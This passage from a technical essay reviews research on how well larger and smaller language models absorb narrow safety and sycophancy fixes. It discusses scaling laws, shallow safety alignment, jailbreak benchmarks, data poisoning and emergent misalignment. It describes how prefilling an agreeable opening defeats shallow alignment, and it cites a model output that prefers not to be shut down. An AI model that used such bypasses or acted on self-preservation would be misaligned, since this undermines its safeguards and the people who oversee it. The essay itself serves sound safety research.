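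Post-training mattered more than size. For the finished chat versions of SmolLM3 and the smaller Olmo3, programs longer than about 10⁴ bits brought little further improvement. The developers had included training data for both tasks in post-training, which may partly explain this and is another reason to start from base models.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured maths, translation, instruction following and another language task, but no safety task. For a sycophancy fix, a developer can roughly gauge how small a change is needed without any training, by putting 1, 5 or 20 of the dialogues in the prompt and testing neighbouring-style items. If the small model does nearly as well as the large one with the same prompt, it needs only a small change too, which counts against the superficial alignment explanation. If it does badly, the result is harder to interpret, because small models may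 also be worse at learning from prompts.

### The objection that more examples keep helping

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, challenged the idea that a few examples are enough. They fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of maths, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. Performance P rose with the number of examples D as a power law:

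P ∝ D^(1/b)

If b were 4, doubling the score would take 16 times as many examples. The law must break down eventually, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, but it held over the tested range.

They also sorted the mistakes of Llama-3 models by type. Formatting mistakes had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling with more. So the hypothesis fits style learning fairly well but skill learning rather badly.

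Judges can easily confuse a model's style with its ability to solve problems. Raghavendra and colleagues trained one version of Llama-3 8B on the 1,000 examples from the original 2023 study and another on 1,000 maths examples. The first version solved 14.7% of the GSM8K problems, and the second solved 46.5%. But GPT-4o preferred the first version's replies on 84.4% of the problems and the second's on only 0.24%, apparently because the first wrote more like a chatbot.

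Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that calling a change small makes no sense without specifying the score it has to reach. Olmo3 32B reached 72.2% with half a kilobyte and 78.4% with 151 kilobytes, and even their largest programs did not raise its score much further. A small change can therefore be enough to reach one score, while a slightly higher score requires far more information.

This is a good reply. Cutting failures from 60% to 20% might be a small change and cutting them from 20% to 2% a large one, so a developer should compare what two models need to reach the same failure rate. If the fix works like the tasks that Raghavendra and colleagues studied, every model should learn the form of the polite disagreement within the first hundred dialogues, while failures on neighbouring-style items, which depend more on judgement, should keep falling as the dose rises.

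Larger models also improved faster as the number of examples grew, although the team could do only a few runs at 70 billion parameters. This result is more directly about sample efficiency.

Besides pre-training, earlier fine-tuning may also affect how much a model absorbs. In another experiment, the team taught about 100 recent news events to two copies of Llama-3 8B. One was the base model, and the other had already been fine-tuned on multi-step questions. They then asked questions that required combining the news with another fact. The base model's failures fell from 88% to 63%, an absorption of 0.28, and the other copy's fell from 73% to 45%, an absorption of 0.38. With 100 questions the difference could be chance, but if it is real, two models with identical pre-training absorbed different amounts of the same material.

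### Changing only the first few words

A small change might also be incomplete. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) describes a problem called shallow safety alignment, in which training mainly changes how a model begins its reply.

The problem arises because a language model writes one token at a time and conditions each on those before it. The probability of a reply y to a prompt x is

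p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

If training makes "I cannot" a likely opening, the rest of a refusal tends to follow. Making such openings more likely was enough to make an unaligned model about as safe as an aligned one. But this protection quickly fails if anything makes the model start its response differently.

Suppose a sycophantic model opens with an objection 5% of the time and agrees with the user 99% of the time after any other opening, so it agrees about 94% of the time overall. A fix that only raises the share of objections to 95% lowers that to 5%, an absorption of about 0.95. If a user then asks the model to begin with "You're right", it still agrees 99% of the time.

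A fix of this kind should do very well on in-style items and badly on any neighbouring-style items where the decision comes later in the reply. For example, when a programmer asks about a faulty function, a model may describe what the code does before giving a verdict. A developer can test for this problem by writing the first few words of an agreeable reply and letting the model continue. If only the strong model recovers, the fix has changed more than that model's openings. If neither model recovers, the gap in absorption may only reflect how often each one starts well.

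Related work also describes small changes. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews evidence that alignment mainly affects early tokens and words that mark style. It also discusses a proposal that safety gains come from slightly reorienting the directions a model uses to make decisions.

However, a model whose safe behaviour is shallow may still recognise harm later in a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn into the middle of a reply, then examined the models' internal activity. The activity distinguished harmful from harmless text, and did so more clearly the longer the reply had gone on. This fits the hypothesis that good behaviour requires only a small change, since the models had the information they needed to stop, although they did not normally use it.

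### The same model with different training methods

If pre-training determined how easy a fix is, the method of fine-tuning should make little difference. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three methods on the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. The first was supervised fine-tuning on 16,000 ordinary examples and 4,000 safety examples. The second added to each safety example a written explanation of why the request was safe or harmful. The third, ORPO, trains a model to favour a good reply over a bad one.

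The absorption figures below are based on two tests. StrongREJECT has 420 harmful prompts in plain and disguised forms, and WildJailbreak has 2,000 prompts designed to get around safety training. The last column shows how often the models refused harmless requests from XSTest before and after training.

| Model | Method | Absorption, StrongREJECT | Absorption, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests refused |
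|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Supervised | 0.48 | 0.14 | 6.0% → 59.6% |
| Llama | With reasoning | 0.90 | 0.18 | 6.0% → 42.8% |
| Llama | ORPO | 0.98 | 0.61 | 6.0% → 34.4% |
| Gemma | Supervised | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.4% → 36.0% |
| Gemma | With reasoning | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.4% → 0.8% |
| Gemma | ORPO | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.4% → 31.6% |
| Qwen | Supervised | 0.78 | 0.31 | 17.2% → 62.4% |
| Qwen | With reasoning | 0.87 | 0.29 | 17.2% → 24.0% |
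| Qwen | ORPO | 0.89 | 0.63 | 17.2% → 32.0% |

Absorption in the same pre-trained Llama ranged from 0.14 to 0.61 on WildJailbreak, depending on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning, which most narrow safety fixes use, did worst on StrongREJECT in all three models and caused the most wrongful refusals. A fix can therefore leave much of a failure in place even when pre-training has made a better result possible.

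ORPO's advantage may come partly from its data. It needs pairs of replies, so it used a separate set of 11,179 safety prompts. Nguyen and colleagues also found that 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance when they ran the same Gemma model twice, so small differences in the table may not mean much.

The next experiment examined how each model produced a refusal internally. It copied activity from one prompt's run into another's and measured how much the tendency to refuse changed. In Llama after supervised fine-tuning, the most influential component was a single attention head, a part that moves information between tokens, and it reduced the tendency to refuse. After training with reasoning, the most influential component was a layer of another type, which increased that tendency. Across all three models, training with reasoning produced the most distinctive internal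 pattern.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that reliance on attention heads explains why supervised fine-tuning left Llama and Gemma especially vulnerable to role-play and similar disguises. This explanation fits Llama better than Gemma, because they also report that Gemma's refusals depended fairly evenly on many components.

The study includes only one size of each model family, so it does not test whether stronger models need a smaller change. It does suggest that how far a fix spreads to similar styles will depend on the training method as well as the model.

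### Whether the change lasts

So far, "more completely" has meant that fewer failures remain immediately after the fix. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that larger models may also lose such a change more quickly.

"Language Models Resist Alignment" calls the tendency to return to pre-training behaviour elasticity, and splits it into resistance and rebound. To test resistance, the researchers saved a model at three points during fine-tuning, then trained later versions on the outputs of earlier ones, and the reverse. Training later versions on earlier outputs gave a lower training loss in every comparison, but often only just. For Llama2-7B on safe replies, one comparison gave 0.2730 against 0.2809. Loss also depends on how predictable the target text is, so this is fairly indirect evidence of resistance.

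The rebound test is more relevant. The team first fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that had seen more good examples started better but deteriorated faster and ended worse. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones deteriorated faster at first and then levelled off. TinyLlama showed the same pattern as its pre-training grew from 2 trillion to 3 trillion tokens.

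Ji and colleagues explain this by comparing a model to springs in series, where the softest spring stretches most. In their theory, further training changes how well a model fits each of its earlier datasets by an amount inversely proportional to the dataset's size:

size of dataset × change in fit ≈ the same constant for every dataset

With 3 trillion tokens of pre-training and 30,000 tokens of dialogues, the formula predicts that the fit to the dialogues would change 100 million times as much as the fit to the pre-training data. That prediction is extreme if taken literally, but it illustrates why a small fix might be fragile. The formula has no term for model size, so the claim about larger models depends on the Qwen experiment. The paper acknowledges that whether elasticity grows with the number of parameters still needs quantitative analysis.

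The size result may instead mean that a larger model learns faster from whatever it sees, including unsafe examples. Faster learning would explain both why it absorbs a fix well and why it loses the fix so easily, without any special pull towards pre-training. It less easily explains why extra good examples led to a worse final result.

Further training on ordinary data would help distinguish the two explanations, because ordinary data doesn't teach the opposite of the fix. If a large model still loses more of its good behaviour than a small one, the more likely reason is that it is returning to its pre-trained behaviour. If it loses much more only when trained on opposing examples, quick learning would be enough to explain the difference.

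The content of pre-training can also affect how well a fix lasts. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared models trained on either safety data or ordinary web text in the final part of pre-training. Both groups received the same kind of supervised fine-tuning and were then trained on general human preferences. During that last stage, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 6.8 percentage points in the models with safety data and by 9.1 points in the others. When the last stage used a lower learning rate, the two groups finished close together. The difference is modest, but it came from the pre-training data rather than model size, and a test immediately after the supervised fine-tuning could have missed it.

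A developer should therefore measure absorption again after training the model on unrelated data, such as 1,000 ordinary instructions. Suppose absorption on neighbouring-style items drops from 0.70 to 0.30 in the large model and from 0.10 to 0.08 in the small one. The large model would still be ahead, but the gap would shrink from 0.60 to 0.22. If the model will be fine-tuned further before release, the second measurement is the one that matters to its users.

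## Testing whether larger models need fewer examples

If the sample efficiency explanation is right, a small model might fail after 300 dialogues only because it needs 3,000. Most of the evidence compares models by parameter count, and very little of it concerns safety.

### Two early results

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained language models of many sizes to predict Python code. Some models started from scratch, and others started from weights pre-trained on ordinary text. The researchers then worked out how much extra Python a from-scratch model would have needed to match a pre-trained model of the same size. They called this the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that when fine-tuning data was scarce it followed

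D_T = k × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

where D_F is the amount of Python used in fine-tuning, N is the number of parameters and k is a constant. The exponent on N is about twice the one on D_F, so making the model 10 times larger was worth roughly as much as 100 times more fine-tuning data.

That figure depends heavily on the pre-training data. When half of it was code in other programming languages, the exponent on D_F fell to 0.096 and the one on N stayed at 0.38. By the same calculation, a tenfold larger model is equivalent to about 9,000 times more data. The figure is higher because extra Python adds less than before, while the effect of model size is unchanged.

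Hernandez and colleagues tested only one target, Python, and only plain text prediction, so they were unsure whether the formula would hold for supervised fine-tuning.

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, counted how many numbers fine-tuning has to adjust. They froze the pre-trained weights θ₀ and trained only a short list v of d numbers, which a fixed random projection P spread across all the weights:

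θ = θ₀ + P(v)

The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the full fine-tuning score. For example, if full fine-tuning gives 85% accuracy, the target is 76.5%.

On the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, with about 3,700 training examples, RoBERTa-Base needed 896 numbers and the larger RoBERTa-Large needed 207. In the older BERT family, the smaller model needed 1,608 and the larger one 1,037. This count, called the dimension, also tended to fall with size across existing models from eight families, and it fell steadily as the team pre-trained their own RoBERTa-Base. In one exception, using a simpler projection that ignored the model's layers, the larger BERT needed more numbers than the smaller one (2,493 against 1,861). The team would have preferred to train a series of models of increasing size but couldn't afford to.

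A lower intrinsic dimension is more direct evidence that stronger models need a smaller change, a premise the superficial alignment explanation lacks. It is only indirect evidence about sample efficiency. Fitting fewer parameters should take fewer examples, but Aghajanyan and colleagues didn't test this by varying the number of examples.

### Trading size against examples

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, did vary both. They pre-trained models with 1 to 16 billion parameters, fine-tuned them on translation and summarisation, and fitted the loss on test data with

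loss = A / (N^a × D^b) + E

where N is the model's size, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. A, E, a and b depend on the task and the training method.

Suppose a large model and a small one reach the same loss. A and E cancel, which leaves

N_large^a × D_large^b = N_small^a × D_small^b

and therefore

D_small / D_large = (N_large / N_small)^(a/b)

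If a/b were 0.5, a tenfold larger model would need about 3.2 times fewer examples, because 10^0.5 is 3.16. A small model would need about 950 dialogues to match a large one trained on 300. The fitted values are much higher:

| Task | Method | a | b | a/b | Data needed by a model half the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | Full fine-tuning | 0.52 | 0.15 | 3.5 | 11 times as much |
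| English–German translation | LoRA | 0.36 | 0.081 | 4.4 | 22 times |
| English–Chinese translation | Full fine-tuning | 0.34 | 0.14 | 2.4 | 5 times |
| English–Chinese translation | LoRA | 0.31 | 0.025 | 12.4 | 5,400 times |
| Summarisation | Full fine-tuning | 0.24 | 0.087 | 2.8 | 7 times |
| Summarisation | LoRA | 0.11 | 0.03 | 3.7 | 13 times |

Even at the lowest of these ratios, a model one-tenth the size would need about 270 times as much data, or 80,000 dialogues instead of 300. At the highest, it would need trillions of times as much.

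The ratio is huge mainly because b is tiny. If extra data hardly helps any model, a small model needs a vast amount of it to make up even a slight disadvantage. The ratio therefore doesn't prove that large models learn far more from each example.

Under the formula, every model improves at the same rate. Tripling D multiplies the reducible part of the loss (the part above E) by 3^−b, whatever N is. With b at 0.15, that is a 15% cut for every model. The larger model is ahead at every value of D, and a similar head start may explain the adversarial training results of Howe and colleagues.

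In the same experiments, larger adapters made almost no difference, with exponents between −0.002 and 0.005, so the extra trainable parameters that an adapter has in a larger model probably don't explain the larger model's advantage. The exponent for pre-training data was lower than the exponent for model size in every setting. A model that is stronger because it trained on more text may therefore need more examples than one that is stronger because it is larger.

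Zhang and colleagues warn that the exponents depend heavily on the task. Their smallest fine-tuning datasets, 8,000 examples for adapters and 100,000 for full fine-tuning, were also far larger than a narrow safety fix would use.

### A head start or faster learning

More recent studies have reached different conclusions about whether larger models learn faster or only start ahead. In 2026, O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, each on 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 examples. Tripling the data lowered the loss by about 20% on one customer dataset and about 8% on another, and these percentages were nearly the same at all three model sizes.

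Size still had a clear effect on the level of the loss. For six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, each trained on 5,000 examples, the part of the loss that depends on size fell as a power of the parameter count N. The exponent was 0.31 to 0.40 with adapters and 0.40 to 0.51 with full fine-tuning. These values are close to the translation exponents, but the uncertainty is wide because there were only six models.

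*Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a family of Romanian language models, provides the evidence for faster learning. Its developers fine-tuned models of different sizes on the same instructions in the same order and compared their losses batch by batch. The larger model's lead kept growing during training. If the lead grows while both losses fall, the larger model must also be improving faster in percentage terms, which is not what O'Neill and colleagues found. However, *Neurograf v1* tracked each model through a single run, while O'Neill and colleagues compared finished runs at different doses. The batch-by-batch comparison would be easy to repeat for a safety fix.

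Results from reinforcement learning are similarly mixed. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that larger models consistently needed fewer examples to improve at maths, but that the benefit of extra size shrank as models grew. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model started out better at maths than a 1-billion-parameter one but gained little more from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pre-training increased its gains much more than the extra parameters did, which suggests that latent knowledge matters more than size.

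In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) found across 24 models that larger ones also picked up unwanted behaviour faster from a small share of the training data, so faster learning in larger models is not specific to safety fixes.

There is therefore good evidence that larger models reach a given loss with fewer examples, at least within one model family. It is not settled whether they also gain more from each example.

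### Very small doses

A dose of 30 or 300 may be too small for these formulas. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, fine-tuned 30 models on between 200 and 1.6 million examples. At small doses the loss fell slowly at first, then more steeply, and only later settled into the usual power law. They call the slow part the pre-power phase and fit the whole curve with

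loss = B / (D_l + D^β) + E

Here D_l is the pre-learned data size, representing how much of the task the model had effectively learned in pre-training. When D^β is small compared with D_l, new examples barely change their sum.

One might expect a large D_l to help a model absorb a fix, but the formula implies the opposite. The share of the initial reducible loss that training removes is

D^β / (D_l + D^β)

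Suppose two models have the same B, a β of 0.5 and a dose of 300, so that D^β is about 17. Training removes 63% of the reducible loss if D_l is 10, but only 15% if D_l is 100. The second model still finishes with much less reducible loss because it started with a tenth as much. It would need a higher β to remove the larger share as well.

Loss and failures may not fall at the same rate, because a model that is close to disagreeing with a user may need only a small drop in loss to start passing many items at once. A developer should therefore plot failures as well as loss, and shouldn't give up on a small model because its curve is flat between 30 and 100 dialogues.

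In *LENSLLM*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) link the slow start to how sharply the loss reacts to changes in the weights, and they expect this sensitivity to fall as the number of fine-tuning examples grows. Their theory rests on an upper limit on the error, so it can't by itself establish when a particular model will start to improve quickly.

Lin and colleagues also found that model size did not predict final loss well across their 30 models, which differed in design and pre-training data. Within the Qwen3 family, where those differences are smaller, the loss fell steadily as size increased. This is another reason to test models of different sizes from the same family.

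### Gaps that more data does not close

The formula from Zhang and colleagues lets any small model catch up if it has enough data, because E is the same for every size. The formula usually used for pre-training doesn't:

loss = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

With unlimited data the last term disappears, but A/N^α remains, and it is larger for a smaller model. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) uses this to divide gaps in loss between models into two types. More data can close the gap if the small model's loss with unlimited data would be lower than the loss the large model has reached. If it would still be higher, closing the gap requires a larger model.

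The same two models can have either type of gap, depending on how many dialogues the large one has been trained on. Suppose, as an invented example, that a large model would reach a loss of 0.10 with unlimited data and a small one 0.30, and that training on only D dialogues adds 2.6/√D to each. After 30 dialogues the large model is at 0.57, which the small model can match with about 90. After 300 dialogues the large model is at 0.25, which the small model cannot reach with any amount of data.

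It is hard to tell from fine-tuning data which formula is right. Zhang and colleagues tried both, and the two formulas predicted held-out results about equally well. The formula that allows catching up had a lower average error for model size on English–German translation (0.0048 against 0.0079), but a slightly higher error on summarisation (0.014 against 0.013).

Huang and colleagues also explain why a small model might never learn something. They start with a simple network that learns many tasks at once and has room for N features. Each feature's value to the network, which they call its utility, is

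utility = frequency of the task × importance of the feature within the task

They prove that the best network of a given size keeps the N features with the highest utility. Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one makes up 5%, and in each task the first feature has an importance of 1, the second 1/4, the third 1/9, and so on. The common task's five highest utilities are 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, and the rare task's highest is 0.05. A network with room for four features therefore learns only features of the common task, while one with room for five also learns the rare task's first feature.

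The small network learns from rare examples but doesn't retain what it learns. Each training step changes the weights to reduce the current errors. As long as the network still makes errors on the common task, the steps that correct them overwrite the changes made by the last rare example, and the network has to start again with the next one. A large network eventually makes so few errors on the common task that those steps change the weights only slightly. It therefore keeps what it learned from one rare example and can add to it with the next.

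To test this, Huang and colleagues withheld examples of a rare task for a while and then presented them all together, which kept the task's overall frequency the same. Between these bursts, narrow networks lost most of what they had learned, while wide ones kept it. Training for ten times as long did not lower the loss further.

They then pre-trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted two artificial tasks into this text: modular addition (adding numbers that wrap round, like hours on a clock) and comparing tokens by a hidden order. Examples of these tasks appeared at rates ranging from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarest versions, and they also did well on pairs of tokens they had not trained on, so they had not just memorized answers. In the 20-million-parameter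 model, ordinary text often pushed the neurons used for the comparison task in directions that affected the task. In the 1-billion-parameter model, this interference was close to zero on average.

These results are about pre-training and don't show that small models can't absorb a fix. Huang and colleagues say developers can still teach small models the missing tasks in post-training. They present their account as a complement to sample efficiency, not a replacement for it. They did not test very large models, and in the language models they varied only how often a task appeared, not how complex it was.

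When a fix of 300 dialogues is the only training data, it also doesn't compete with a common task. Competition is more likely when a developer mixes the fix into other data, as Bianchi and colleagues did with their safety examples. A developer could test for this by training one copy of each model on the dialogues alone and another on a mixture. If the small model falls behind only with the mixture, interference from the other data is a likely cause, and raising the share of safety dialogues may help more than adding new ones.

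Huang and colleagues' results may matter most for the latent knowledge explanation. If small models drop rare skills during pre-training, a large model will have more of these skills for safety fine-tuning to bring out.

### The dose curve

The most direct test of sample efficiency is to train each model at several doses, such as 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 dialogues, and plot its failures against the dose. The invented figures below show two ways the small model's results could turn out. They continue the original example, in which both models failed 60% of in-style items before the fix.

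| Dialogues | Large model fails | Small model fails, if it catches up | Small model fails, if it levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 36% | 55% | 55% |
| 100 | 17% | 48% | 47% |
| 300 | 6% | 36% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 17% | 33% |
| 3,000 | 4% | 6% | 32% |

If the small model catches up, it needs ten times as many dialogues as the large model to reach the same failure rate. It reaches 36% after 300 dialogues, where the large model needed 30, and 6% after 3,000, where the large model needed 300. On a logarithmic scale, its curve is the large model's curve shifted to the right, as expected if the models differ in sample efficiency. If the small model instead levels off at 32%, a shortage of examples can't be the main problem. The two cases look identical at 300 dialogues, the number the developer first tried.

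Published dose curves for safety training show that levelling off is common, but they don't compare sizes. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), a Llama 3.1 model gave unsafe replies 2.75% of the time after 600 safety examples, 1.00% after 1,000 and 0.70% after 1,800. *SafeMERGE* (2025) covers four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These are their harmfulness scores on one benchmark, where lower is better:

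| Safety examples | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 8.9 | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 500 | 1.8 | 7.1 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| 2,500 | 1.5 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 8.7 |

All four models stopped improving by 1,000 examples, and both Qwen models then got worse. The four levelled off at quite different scores despite being almost the same size, and the oldest, Llama 2, did best. A developer comparing two models from different families could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of size.

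Each larger set of dialogues should contain the smaller ones, so that the doses differ only in the dialogues added. At 30 dialogues, the choice of dialogues could affect the result considerably, so the developer should repeat the small doses with different random selections. Lin and colleagues used three selections for each dose.

Runs with more dialogues also train for more steps. If every run makes one pass through its data, 3,000 dialogues give 100 times as many steps as 30. A useful extra run makes ten passes through 300 dialogues, which gives as many steps as one pass through 3,000. If the small model does equally well in both runs, it needed longer training, not more examples.

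The results of such a run may depend on whether the developer measures loss or behaviour. O'Neill and colleagues found that loss on held-out examples was lowest after about two passes and then rose, while the judged quality of the output stayed level or improved through eight passes. Training on fresh examples lowered the loss when repeating earlier ones did not.

Even if the small model would eventually catch up, it may need too many examples to be practical. A developer can probably write 3,000 dialogues instead of 300, but if the true ratio is closer to the ones for translation, switching to a larger model would cost less than writing the extra dialogues.

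### Neighbouring-style items at equal in-style loss

A more sample-efficient model needs fewer dialogues to reach a given in-style loss. Once the small model has trained on enough extra dialogues to match the large model's in-style loss, sample efficiency gives no reason to expect a gap between them on neighbouring-style items.

In the example, the developer would compare the large model after 300 dialogues with the small one after 3,000, since both then fail 6% of in-style items. The large model fails 18% of neighbouring-style items. If the small model fails about 20% of them, sample efficiency is enough to explain the original gap. If it fails 45%, the models have learned different things from the dialogues, and a lack of examples can't be the reason, because the small model had ten times as many.

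The extra dialogues give the small model an advantage in this test. They are likely to cover more subjects and phrasings, which should help it with unfamiliar items.

Two models of the same size can have equal loss and still behave differently. Zhang and colleagues tested their translation models on language pairs absent from the fine-tuning data. Adapters and prompt tuning (which trains a short artificial prompt) generally did better on these pairs than full fine-tuning, particularly with large models, even when full fine-tuning did better on the trained pair. The developer should therefore use the same training method for both models.

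The models should also come from the same family. O'Neill and colleagues found that lower loss went with better output within a family but not reliably between families, partly because different families split text into different tokens. Two models that both fail 6% of in-style items may be too close to the limit to tell apart, so it is worth matching them at higher failure rates too. In the table, they also match at 36% and 17%.

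## Testing whether stronger models infer a broader rule

A model could infer a narrow rule from the dialogues, such as "disagree in this kind of prompt", or a broad one, such as "do not defer to false claims". Under the abstraction explanation, stronger models infer the broad rule more readily.

### Prior odds and varied examples

Bayes' rule gives a simple picture of how this could work. It starts with the odds a model gives the broad rule over the narrow one before fine-tuning, and multiplies them by a factor for each example:

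odds after = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Here rᵢ is the probability of the assistant's reply in example i under the broad rule, divided by its probability under the narrow rule.

Suppose, as an invented case, that the odds of broad to narrow start at 1:100 in a weak model and 1:4 in a strong one. The developer adds an example in a new form, in which the assistant corrects a hesitant programmer. Under the broad rule, that correction is 96% likely. The narrow rule doesn't cover hesitant programmers, so the correction stays at the model's old rate of 24%. The example therefore favours the broad rule by a factor of 4. If every new form does the same, the probability of the broad rule rises like this:

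| Examples in new forms | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.91 | above 0.99 |

An example that repeats the original template has a factor of 1, because both rules predict the same reply. Three hundred such examples leave the two models at their starting values of 0.01 and 0.20, even if both models now pass every in-style item. The variety of the examples in a fix therefore matters as well as their number.

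The strong model starts with a 25-fold advantage, equivalent to about 2.3 new forms. The gap between the models is widest after two forms, at 0.66, and falls to 0.09 after five. If this picture is right, a developer could bring the weak model level with the strong one by adding more kinds of example, but not by adding more examples of the same kind. This fails if the weak model's candidates don't include the broad rule, because hypothesis collapse can only choose between rules that a model already has.

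Fine-tuning does not literally apply Bayes' rule, and a model can end up somewhere between two rules. The illustration also assumes that stronger models start with better odds, which is the point in dispute.

### The training text behind a model's output

The earliest evidence for that assumption comes from pre-training. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) estimated which training texts did most to make a model produce a given output. They compared models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Retraining a model without each text would cost far too much, so they approximated the effect from the final weights θ:

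influence of text z = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

L is the model's loss on the text, and f is the log-probability of the output. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of weight change that raises a quantity fastest, and H describes how the overall training loss curves around θ. A text has a high influence if learning it would change the weights in a way that also makes the output more likely.

One output was an assistant's reply that it would rather not be shut down. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential texts all shared short strings of words with the exchange but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. For the largest model, the top texts included a scene in which a spaceship's computer is sorry that its crew must leave, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. The contrast was similar for an arithmetic problem about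 selling clips. One influential text for the smallest model was a court case about clips that should have held up a lift, while the top texts for the largest model were worked calculations.

In the result most relevant to a developer, Grosse and colleagues took the ten English texts with the most influence on two exchanges and measured their influence on Korean and Turkish translations of those exchanges. The English texts had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size. A translation resembles a neighbouring-style item because it keeps the content and changes the form.

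Even the largest model generalized less abstractly than these examples suggest. A text's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order. For simple facts, models of both sizes drew on texts that stated the fact. The method is also known to be an imperfect estimate of what retraining would do, and the team could search only part of the training data.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same method on two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. Documents that helped the models calculate one slope tended to help them calculate others, which suggests that the models had learned a procedure rather than looking up answers. Both models relied less on any single document for reasoning than for recalling facts, and this difference was larger in the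 35-billion-parameter model. Ruis and colleagues interpret the larger difference as a sign of greater data efficiency, so it may support the sample efficiency explanation as much as this one.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran the first systematic test of whether influence functions find the right text in pre-training data. They removed all the sentences they could find with a certain grammatical pattern, retrained the model and confirmed that it did worse on the pattern. They then checked whether influence functions traced the original model's ability to the removed sentences. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential sentences had the pattern. For reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself", no more than 30% did, although a keyword search found the reflexives perfectly.

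Many of the other sentences were indirectly related, such as "the boy hurt his knee". For reflexives, these sentences became more common as the models grew and trained on more text. This agrees with the 2023 finding, but the evidence comes from small models, each trained once, and covers only one grammatical pattern.

Other evidence suggests that size matters less. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) trained language models with 40 to 760 million parameters on ten different datasets. The datasets that gave a 57-million-parameter model a low loss on a test generally did the same for the largest model. This result is a good reason to doubt that small and large models learn entirely different things from the same text. But a correlation doesn't measure the size of each improvement, so the same dataset could be best for two models even if one of them generalizes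 more broadly from it.

Together, these studies make it plausible that larger models connect texts by meaning more than small ones do. None measured what models learn from a few hundred fine-tuning examples.

### Emergent misalignment and model size

Emergent misalignment is a well-measured case of a model learning a broad lesson from narrow fine-tuning data. A model trained to write code with hidden security flaws may start giving harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. If stronger models infer broader rules, emergent misalignment should be worse in larger models.

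In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested this on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, with 5,400 examples. Each copy then completed 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10, and the difference between the two copies' scores measured the severity of the effect.

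Severity correlated with model size at 0.67, but with only 13 models, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 0.9. Only two of the 12 open models, Qwen3-235B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1, showed a significant effect in both training runs. Three more showed it in one run. One of those three was the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1, which is just as large, so post-training may matter too. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the two models with the largest effects could be driving the correlation.

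The timing is an even bigger problem for the abstraction explanation. On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the coding task before the broader misbehaviour became detectable. By step 8 of 40, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task but showed no significant misalignment. Llama-3.1-70B had learned 87% by step 28. Unlike Llama, DeepSeek therefore spent most of its run training on a task it had nearly mastered. Some of the apparent effect of size could come from the largest model learning faster and then overtraining for longer.

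A second experiment used reckless medical advice in place of code. The correlation with model size rose to 0.90, all 12 models became misaligned, and the effect appeared much earlier in training. The test sentences are partly about harm and safety, so they are closer to medical advice than to code. Models seem to extend what they learn to similar cases early in training and to less similar cases later, if at all.

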